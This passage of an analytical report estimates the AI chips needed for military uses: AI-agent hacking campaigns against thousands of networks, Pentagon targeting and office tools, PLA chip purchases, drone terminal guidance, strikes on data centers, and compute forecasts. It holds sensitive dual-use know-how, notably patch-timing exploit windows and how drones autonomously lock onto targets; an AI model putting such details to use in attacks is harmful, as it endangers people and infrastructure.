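Three black-market orders of the size mentioned earlier would provide enough chips for the one-year campaign. The 30-day campaign would need most of Huawei's data center at Horinger. The two-day campaign would need more than half of all the AI chips in mainland China, but only about 7% of those held by American owners. An owner of 2,000 H100s could complete about 35,000 such operations in a year but only about 190 in two days.

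Few campaigns would need 100,000 separate exploits. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Epoch AI, and a single exploit works against all those running the same vulnerable version. An attacker needs separate operations mainly for separate networks, such as those of ministries, ports and power companies, each with its own layout and mistakes. These operations might be much cheaper. At $50 each, the cost of the fastest run on Zero Energy, every number in the table falls to a twentieth of its value, and the two-day campaign needs about 52,000 H100s. Falling prices would reduce that number further, but alert defenders would raise it.

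An attacker with few chips could stockpile both software flaws and access to networks in peacetime, though it would lose some of that access whenever defenders found intruders or replaced old systems. Large numbers of chips are most useful to an attacker who must act within days, perhaps because a war has begun unexpectedly or because a newly published flaw will soon be fixed. Reading what AI agents steal from thousands of networks would take still more inference.

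A few copies of a model are therefore enough to build an exploit, search for a weakness in one cipher or break into one poorly guarded network. Attacking thousands of different networks in the same week takes many copies.

### Why defenders need chips too

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Someone has to fix each vulnerability and get the fix to users.

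Every published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates weekly. If a fix becomes public just after one update, an attacker who needs 48 hours to develop an exploit has five days to use it before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Defenders could also use AI to identify which fixes are the most dangerous to publish early. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Testing a thousand fixes at $1,000 each would cost $1 million and occupy about 700 H100s for a month.

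Defenders can share much of this work. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, the repair protects every user, including armies that own no AI chips. Checking a country's own networks is harder to share, because only someone with access can see how a ministry has set up its servers. AISI tried several leading models on a copy of its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. It expects that the models would find more with larger token budgets.

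During an attack, defenders also need inference immediately to track the intruders and close the routes they are using. According to Martin, David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Once they are, defenders will need enough chips for the heaviest day of attacks, and the attacker will decide when that day comes.

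## What armed forces run in data centers and on board weapons

The American and Chinese armed forces are adopting large language models, mostly in data centers, for intelligence work, targeting and paperwork. Ukraine and Russia put much smaller models on drones, where a chip that costs a few hundred dollars does all the inference. Based on public information, neither use needs close to the millions of copies in the calculations above.

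### Maven and GenAI.mil

Palantir supplies the US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. It combines intelligence and data from many sources for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

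Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets, about 340 a day, in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested and ranked targets. Stanley's figure counts strikes, so it doesn't measure how many of the targets the software found or how often it was wrong.

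The number of targets allows a rough estimate of the computing. Suppose a language model worked on each target 1,000 times, reading 25,000 tokens of reports and writing 1,000 tokens each time. For 340 targets a day, it would write about 4,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 suggest that three GB200 chips could do this, running about 110 copies of the model at once. The estimate leaves out the models that search satellite pictures and drone video, and a closed model might need several times as many chips. But even a hundred times as much work would need only a few hundred chips.

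Far more people use GenAI.mil, a service the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for office work and similar tasks. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. In September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. The two figures can't both be correct counts of people unless Mazol's was out of date.

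The table gives estimates of how many chips the service might need, based on rates from earlier sections. Staff had created 100,000 agents on the service by April, though probably few of them run all day.

| Assumed use | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 1.7 million people use it as much as DeepSeek's chatbot users do | 210 H200s |
| 500,000 people each get a million tokens of output a day, with 25,000-token prompts | 3,300 GB200s |
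| The same, with 128,000-token prompts | 39,000 GB200s |
| 100,000 coding agents run without pause | 71,000 H200s or 1,700 GB300s |

The figure of a million tokens a day is Epoch's estimate for Meta employees, who probably use AI much more heavily than most soldiers do. Even the largest of these fleets would use less than 1% of the AI computing in the United States.

### A shortage of secure chips

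Pentagon officials nevertheless say they don't have enough computing. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants the department to choose smaller models when those are good enough, so that it spends less on inference. Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges.

Mazol's explanation was that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, and that secure computing is scarce and expensive. Oliverio reports in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information. Mazol also wants to put the best models on the secret and top-secret networks, which will require chips the department trusts with classified material.

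He was also asking Congress for money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. The program he wants, AI Arsenal, would build data centers that the government owns and contractors run. It would also put computing in the regions where the Pentagon most expects to fight, and in containers that units can take into the field.

The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing. If its armed forces can still run short, a national lead in computing doesn't automatically produce a military one. In a long war the government could take over commercial data centers, but it would first have to separate their networks and clear their staff for secret work. In the first weeks, a smaller state that had already secured a few thousand chips might have as many ready for classified work as the United States.

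Containers like these may be another way for a military to manage with few chips. In Discoverer's setup, a server of eight H200s running Kimi K2.6 can handle up to 256 requests at once. It draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator on a trailer can supply. A brigade with one such server could use a large model even if it lost its connection to every data center.

### What the People's Liberation Army asks for

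Most of the public evidence about China comes from notices in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe what they want to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of these notices from 2023 and 2024 and found units seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting.

Military units often name DeepSeek's models in later requests. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information from them, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. Units have also sought such models for propaganda, cyber training and medical records.

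IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. One project, from May, required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. The models can run this way because their weights are open, but an isolated network can't send extra work to a rented data center in Malaysia. The PLA therefore needs secure chips of its own, much as the Pentagon does.

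The notices show what units want, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices are also few. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools in six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds every day.

### How many chips the records show

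WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. Over 540 of them name a particular chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, and the A800, a variant with slower links between chips, appears in 70. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* also reports that the two account for nearly half of the requests. These counts are a poor measure of computing power because a record may cover one chip or hundreds.

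A few purchases and requests include enough detail to estimate the number of chips. The figures for universities come from C4ADS, an American research organization, and from a Reuters investigation of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles.

| Buyer | Purchase or request | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on infrared and electromagnetic modeling | 16 |
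| Northwestern Polytechnical, January 2026 | Seven months' use of H200 servers, under two contracts | 16 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October 2026 | H200s for its management school | 2 |
| Universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | Restricted American-designed chips | at least 56 |
| PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | Rented chip time worth 20 million yuan | about 230 for a year |
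| National University of Defense Technology | A cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million | up to about 3,800 |

The estimate for the Joint Logistics Support Force assumes a price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, which one supplier listed for Nvidia's H800. The estimate for the cluster assumes eight AI chips in every server, but some servers may have had fewer or none.

Sixteen H100s are enough for the laboratory's purpose. The two models it named have 70 billion and 32 billion weights, and at 4 bits per weight they take up about 51 GB together. One H100 can hold both, so the laboratory could run sixteen copies of the pair.

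All the purchases in the table total a few thousand chips, about as many as one or two large orders on the Chinese black market. The PLA surely has more, because it has no reason to publish its most sensitive contracts. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't judge from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

### Nvidia or Huawei

Jensen Huang argued that the PLA didn't need American chips and, for security reasons, couldn't rely on them. Some of the evidence supports him. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read require Chinese technology. Cheung and Lau report that one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek tools went to a Shanxi company whose computing equipment relies mainly on Huawei processors. Reuters found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, but it couldn't confirm that they were moving away from Nvidia (Taipei Times, 2025).

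But units also kept asking for Nvidia chips. WireScreen found that some tried to buy Chinese-brand servers with American processors inside, so a record of a Chinese server doesn't prove that its chips are Chinese.

Prices suggest that the controls no longer cause such buyers much trouble. Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical, which has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001, paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s, or about $61,500 each. Renting eight for seven months cost around 441,000 yuan. If each contract covered one server, that is about $1.50 per chip-hour, less than the $2 implied by LMSYS's figures for an H100. At these prices, buying eight would cost as much as renting eight for more than four and a half years.

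C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that buyers often hide a few restricted chips inside large orders for many products and use their academic status to justify the imports. WireScreen still found failed tenders and supplier shortages, and concluded that export controls had slowed the PLA's purchases but not ended them.

### Gregory Allen's argument

In a December 2026 NPR interview, Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, explained why American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). He had laid out the reasoning behind the export controls in a 2022 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies to share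 technology with the armed forces. If an exporter can't tell a civilian buyer from a military one, Allen wrote, the only reliable way to keep chips from the military is to stop selling them to the whole country.

Similarly, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission says in its annual report that the PLA wants advanced chips to build AI into its weapons, command systems and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

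The procurement records support Allen's claim that the military gets what civilian China gets, but they are weaker evidence that it needs large numbers of chips. American chips probably help the PLA most by letting companies such as DeepSeek train better models, which the military can then run on a few servers. McFaul and Bresnick also put this route ahead of direct purchases. This is a good argument for limiting China's ability to train models, but it doesn't show that a shortage of inference computing holds back the PLA. The military could also get such models if a company in another country trained them and published the weights.

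### How a drone follows a target without its pilot

Drones provide the strongest evidence against a limit based on data centers. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone nears its target, enemy jamming gets stronger and the ground begins to block the signal, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred meters. A small computer on the drone can take over the steering for that distance.

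The drone's camera takes about 30 pictures a second. A small neural network called a detector processes each one and marks anything that resembles a tank, a truck or another object from its training. While the radio still works, the pilot selects one of these objects. A program called a tracker then compares each picture with the one before and works out where the object has moved. The autopilot steers to keep the object in the middle of the picture until the drone hits it. Simpler versions have no detector and follow the patch of the picture the pilot chose.

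Detecting objects in video takes little computing. YOLOv8n, a widely used detector that the company Ultralytics released in 2023, has 3.2 million weights and performs about 8.7 billion operations on each picture, or about 260 billion a second at 30 pictures a second. Nvidia's smallest Jetson Orin kit, which costs $249, can in theory perform 67 trillion operations a second, more than 250 times as many.

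| | Drone detector | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.2 million | 1 trillion |
| Memory for the weights | about 3 MB | about 500 GB |
| Typical hardware | one small board | a server with eight H200s |
| Power | 7 to 25 watts | about 10,000 watts |

A state that can't buy Nvidia's board can use other processors. The Chinese company Rockchip sells one rated at 6 trillion operations a second, which is still more than twenty times what this detector needs.

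### Hit rates in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. For a force short of drones, that would be like having at least three and a half times as many, and none of the gain comes from a data center.

The figures are estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Jakub Jajcay, who flew attack drones with a Ukrainian unit, wrote in June 2025 that 43% of the unit's flights hit their targets. The rate was 20% to 30% when missions that the unit had to turn down or abandon were included. Bad weather and faulty drones caused some of the failures, and better guidance software wouldn't prevent faults such as a warhead failing to explode. Both armies also fly drones that avoid jamming without AI, by sending video through a thin optical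 fiber that trails behind them.

AI guidance was still rare in 2024. By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with it that year, out of nearly 2 million. In July 2025, the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

Russia uses the same kind of hardware. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets on its own. It contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made board. American rules and Nvidia's policy forbid sales to Russia, but robot makers and hobbyists around the world buy Jetsons, so a Russian agent can get them from resellers in many countries.

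The controls on China are not aimed at chips like the Jetson Orin. Based on Gupta and Reddie's comparison with the H200, a Jetson Orin rates about 1,100 units on the Bureau of Industry and Security's scale, below the main threshold of 4,800 in the bureau's 2023 rule. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* cites a Business Insider report that PLA units sought Nvidia chips for servers and a robot dog.

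Counts of data-center chips leave out the chips on board weapons. If each of the 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had carried a Jetson Orin that powerful, the fleet would have had the combined peak speed of about 140,000 H200s, more than Huawei's campus at Horinger. But nobody could combine those chips to run a large model, and most would last for only one flight.

### Whether a drone can carry a language model

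Some Chinese military researchers hope to put language models on drones too. Cheung and Lau cite a study that says DeepSeek's model can run on small platforms because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. The full model is too big for that. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 335 GB even at 4 bits each, while the smallest Jetson Orin kit has 8 GB of memory. Experts at a PLA artillery academy correctly judge R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles, but they recommend V3 as a more compact alternative even though the two models are the same size.

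The small versions that DeepSeek trained on R1's output would fit in the kit's memory. The 7-billion-weight version takes up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. The kit can read its memory at about 102 GB a second, so it could generate at most 29 tokens a second, which is nearly the slowest speed that users accept from a chatbot. That might be fast enough to turn a spoken order into a flight plan. It is much too slow to guide a drone onto a moving truck, which the detector does better.

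The same experts worry about reliability and report that V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning too many targets. Other Chinese evaluations found uneven response times on poor networks. A small copy of V3 would probably do worse.

### What still needs large models

Supporters of the chip argument can reply that on-board models handle only the last step of an attack. A drone's detector can recognize a tank, but it can't select which bridge to attack next week. Finding targets, supplying drones and coordinating thousands of units across a front may still require large models, and the side with more chips would do those jobs better.

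In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia to attack bombers at several air bases. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish their planned routes. But the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare, and the on-board software could guide those drones only because planners had already chosen the routes and targets.

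People did that planning, though, and Ukraine managed a very large drone war in 2024 and 2025 without a big stock of AI chips. So no one has yet shown that coordination needs large models, even if they would help. Maven's rapid growth during the war with Iran is some evidence that commanders find such software useful. But by the estimate above, the language model's part in building a target list needs only a few chips.

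Future drones might need more help from data centers, for example if commanders want thousands of them to change plans together as a battle develops. They might need less if drones that can still communicate with one another share the work. In either case, training new detectors is not much of an obstacle, because a model with a few million weights can be trained on one server. Collecting and labeling the pictures takes more effort than the computing.

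### Data centers as targets

Data centers can't be hidden or moved, and both of the largest wars since 2022 have included attacks on them. Early in its invasion of Ukraine, Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center, according to a June 2022 Microsoft report. Ukraine lost little because its parliament had changed a law a week before the invasion to let the government store its data with cloud companies, and officials moved much of it to data centers elsewhere in Europe.

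In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates during the war with Iran, and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Serious disruption at two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region affected banks and payment companies, among others. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

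The strikes show that cheap drones can disable expensive computing, but not how much AI inference an attacker could destroy, because these were general-purpose cloud sites. A company can restore lost model weights from a backup in hours, but replacing thousands of AI chips takes much longer when demand exceeds supply.

The risk from attacks on data centers depends on how a state spreads its chips. Horinger has about 4.5% of the AI computing on the Chinese mainland, and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 8% of the American total. Losing either site would set the country back, but it would keep most of its inference capacity. Location matters too. Iran's drones could reach Amazon's sites in the Gulf, but Iran had no easy way to strike Tennessee. The Pentagon's plan to put computing in the regions where it expects to fight would bring more chips within an enemy's reach.

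A small state that kept 2,000 chips in one building might lose them all in one attack. Because inference divides easily, the state could instead spread them across 250 servers in 250 basements, each with its own copy of an open-weight model, and an enemy would have to find them one by one. If a state rents its computing abroad, an enemy can cut it off without attacking a building, by damaging cables or putting pressure on the owner. Destroying servers or cutting off access to them doesn't stop a drone that is already in the air with its model on board.

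### A comparison by task

Export controls are most effective at restricting the chips needed for tasks that run many copies of a large model at once. These tasks also have the least evidence from actual wars. The best-documented use, guiding a drone to its target, depends on chips that the controls barely restrict.

The numbers of copies below are rough. Those for target lists and office work come from the estimates for Maven and GenAI.mil above, and the one for cyberattacks is based on tests rather than on any known military campaign.

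| Task | Where inference happens | Size of model | Copies at once | Do export controls reach the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone after it loses its link | On the drone | Millions of weights | One per drone | Hardly, because the chips are cheap and in wide civilian use |
| Running a small language model on a robot or vehicle | On board | A few billion weights | One per vehicle | Hardly, for the same reason |
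| Helping a brigade's staff in the field | A server in a container | Up to about a trillion weights | Up to about 250 per server | Not for a handful of servers |
| Building a target list | A secure data center | Up to a trillion weights or more | About 110 for 340 targets a day | Not at this scale |
| Office work for a large armed force | Data centers, some of them secure | Tens of billions of weights or more | Up to about 165,000 | Partly, for states with few chips |
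| Breaking into thousands of networks within days | Data centers | The most capable available | Thousands or more | Yes, if the attacker can't wait |
| Planning and coordinating a whole campaign | Secure data centers | Probably the most capable available | Unknown | Only if the number turns out to be large |

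## Scenarios and forecasts of how many states can use AI at military scale

Several groups have forecast in detail how AI computing will be divided over the next few years. Most of them want to know whether the United States or China will have the better models. They don't estimate how many states could run enough copies of a model to matter in a war, but their figures are good enough to calculate a rough number.

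### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which the AI systems of an American company, OpenBrain, speed up its research until they far surpass human researchers. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, China responds in 2026 by starting to send every new chip it can make or smuggle to one enormous site, which comes to hold 10% of the world's AI computing. In 2027, as its software falls behind, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, but it remains three to six months behind through 2028.

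*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, explains why the theft doesn't close the gap and why the gap is so short. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%, and it expects these shares to hold through 2027. That gives the United States five times as much computing as China. But American chips are divided among many companies. Google had the most, with about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%.

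In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into a single project that has 10% of the world's computing power. The leading American company grows to between 15% and 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. China briefly catches up using stolen weights, but the American company pulls ahead again because it can run more experiments.

The essay also concludes that China couldn't make up the difference with more researchers, because new ideas have to be tested on chips. In the group's model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25-fold. If that relationship held at every scale, a project with a tenth as many AI researchers as its rival would progress about a third as fast. The 25-fold figure is an assumption built into the model, but it is one of the few explicit estimates of how much extra copies of an AI researcher would speed up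 progress, and it implies strongly diminishing returns.

AI 2027's compute forecast projects that AI research will move 50 times as fast as normal by the third quarter of 2027. At that pace, a three-month lag would equal about 12 years of progress at the normal rate.

The scenario gives much less support to the idea that a thief can't run enough copies. In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain runs an average of 600,000 copies on 6% of its computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents. A Chinese project with 10 million H100-equivalents could run about 360,000 copies of the same model at the same speed on 6% of its chips, or about 6 million if it stopped all other work. These figures for China are inferred from the forecast's figures for OpenBrain. They suggest that both countries could use the stolen model on a very large scale, and that China's disadvantage would be having an older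 model.

The assumption about concentration now looks too favorable to China. At the end of 2025, 10% of the world's AI computing was about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of mainland China. Huawei's site at Horinger had about 0.4% of the world total.

### Later revisions

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed since it was published. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate its authors later raised to roughly 75%. At 65%, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026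 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that the forecast dates had moved slightly earlier.

The essay's reasoning implies that delay helps China. With weak enforcement of export controls, the group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to almost disappear by 2030. But it expected strict enforcement to give the United States a strong lead until 2035 or later, because China would not be able to make enough good chips of its own until the late 2030s.

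The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and describes how the United States and China could delay it by ten years. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Many states could then have excellent models, and their security would depend partly on whether their data centers survived.

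Attacks on data centers could come much earlier. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that China might, for example, strike American data centers if it expected to reach superintelligence three months after the United States.

A commenter in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, in which case limits on big data centers would achieve little. Another commenter replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. But even if a large laboratory found the algorithm, a state with a few servers could use it once somebody published it.

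### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two outcomes that depend mainly on American policy. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The copying works by distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, often collected through fake accounts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this can cut the computing needed to match a leading model severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works best for narrow abilities. On a mathematics test, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 7 billion weights scored 92.8%, compared with 97.3% for the original. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it scored 49.1%,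 compared with 71.5%.

Anthropic cites an outside study's estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, the catch-up formula used earlier gives a lag of 1.0 to 2.2 years for an 11-fold gap. That is close to Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months, though Anthropic doesn't say it used this calculation.

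The same formula would put China 0.9 to 1.8 years behind today, given a gap of about sevenfold. But the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leaders by about four months. Copying probably explains much of the difference. To gain a lead as long as Anthropic hopes for, the United States would therefore have to stop the copying as well as limit China's chips, and copying is harder to police.

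Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in this argument. It has accused three of those developers of distilling its models. The paper's recommendations would restrict those companies' computing, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. Its figures for Huawei agree with other estimates, but the 12-to-24-month lead is Anthropic's own projection.

Of these forecasts, Anthropic's discusses war the most. Anthropic argues that a government could field a model's new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It also expects a large American lead to deter aggression. The paper doesn't estimate how many model copies or chips any of these uses would require.

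In the second outcome, China's chip industry is still weak, but the balance of power shifts toward China because its government and companies adopt AI faster. Anthropic evidently thinks a state can gain a military advantage with fewer chips and slightly worse models, if it has enough chips and its models are good enough.

### Trading access or enforcing controls

Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections compare all the AI computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the first scenario, the Trump administration makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 chips.

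| Policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading access | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Without strict enforcement, the lead in the second scenario would be sixfold in 2027. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

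By 2030, the size of the American lead depends as much on how well Chinese factories do as on American policy. Strict enforcement makes the lead more than three times as large as it would be under a deal if the factories do badly, but only about 1.7 times as large if they do well.

The figures for a deal probably understate the American lead in a war between the two countries. Some of the computing counted as available to China would be in data centers run by American companies, which could cut off Chinese customers on the first day. A deal might therefore give China more computing in peacetime without giving its armed forces any more in wartime. It could still help them indirectly by freeing chips in China.

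### What Huawei can make

The supply of high-bandwidth memory will mainly determine how quickly China's chip production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will ship 23 million. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Much of the rest depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

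Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR, which makes up about half of the 2026 total, uses slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Huawei intends the chip for prefill, where memory speed matters less, and saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles decode. This is a sensible way to get more inference out of a limited supply, but it would help much less with training.

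If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, the figure would be 3.2%. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire also argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

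Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it approaches the world's total at the end of 2025.

These percentages compare China with a fast-growing rival, but an army's needs may not grow with Nvidia's sales. At the rates used earlier for Horinger, one year's output of a million H100-equivalents could run about 1.6 million copies of Kimi K2.6 on 128,000-token prompts. If Huawei's chips were a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's, they could still run 400,000. So even under Epoch's low forecast for Huawei, China would add several hundred thousand copies a year to what it can already run.

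### Europe and the rest of the world

Forecasters disagree more about countries outside the United States and China, and this disagreement affects the number of capable states more than the argument about China does. *Europe 2031*, a scenario that uses some numbers from *AI 2027*, forecasts AI data center capacity by region. World capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just above 5%. With a much more ambitious policy, Europe's share could reach 15%, mostly by reducing the American share.

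According to an earlier draft of that forecast, the AI Futures Project has a very different view and now expects almost all AI computing to be in the United States or China by the end of the decade.

| Forecast | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's essay, through 2027 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI Futures Project's later view, end of the decade | 84% | almost 16% | close to zero |
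| *Europe 2031*, default case for 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | about 16% |

The AI Futures Project puts the share of computing held by countries other than the two leaders at only about 2% in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's import data, which show those other countries acquiring 18% of the computing added since 2022, unless the AI Futures Project counts American-owned data centers abroad as American.

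If *Europe 2031* is right, several middle powers will have very large amounts of computing by today's standards. France would have about 7.8 gigawatts, or 37% of Europe's 21. At the energy efficiency *AI 2027* forecasts for the end of 2027, that would power roughly 12.5 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what the world had two years earlier. The United Arab Emirates and India have each announced about 5 gigawatts, South Korea 4, Canada 3.6, Saudi Arabia 3.5 and Brazil 2.5. Companies may never build some of these projects, and *Europe 2031* rates the multi-gigawatt ones outside the United States and Europe as the riskiest.

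### How many states could run a million copies

Few of these forecasts deal with military use. Anthropic's claims do, and *Why America Wins* mentions in a single clause that chips could help develop narrow military systems. AI 2027's compute forecast divides a leading company's chips among training, experiments, customers and other civilian purposes, and allocates none to armed forces. Readers therefore have to infer how many states could use AI at military scale.

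Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that a million copies reading 128,000-token prompts need about 240,000 GB200s, or 600,000 H100-equivalents. AI 2027 forecasts that 62 gigawatts will power 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. One gigawatt could therefore run about 2.7 million such copies.

If a state needs a million copies for military work and gives its armed forces a tenth of its chips, it needs about 3.7 gigawatts in total. The table counts the states that would have that much in 2031, using the national figures from *Europe 2031*. For China, it uses a fifth of American capacity, the only ratio that appears in both of Rhodium's scenarios for 2030. The counts are illustrative, and none of the forecasters has published them.

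| Assumption | States with enough computing in 2031 |
|---|---|
| **Starting case:** a million copies, a tenth of chips for the military, no fall in chip time per copy, American lead of 5-fold | 6 |
| **Copies needed:** 100,000 | at least 16 |
| **Copies needed:** 10 million | 2 |
| **Military share:** 1% | 2 |
| **Military share:** 50% | at least 12 |
| **Chip time per copy:** falls to a third | 11 |
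| **Chip time per copy:** falls to a ninth | at least 16 |
| **Enforcement:** American lead over China of 3-fold or 17-fold | 6 |
| **Enforcement and copies needed:** 17-fold lead, 10 million copies | 1 |

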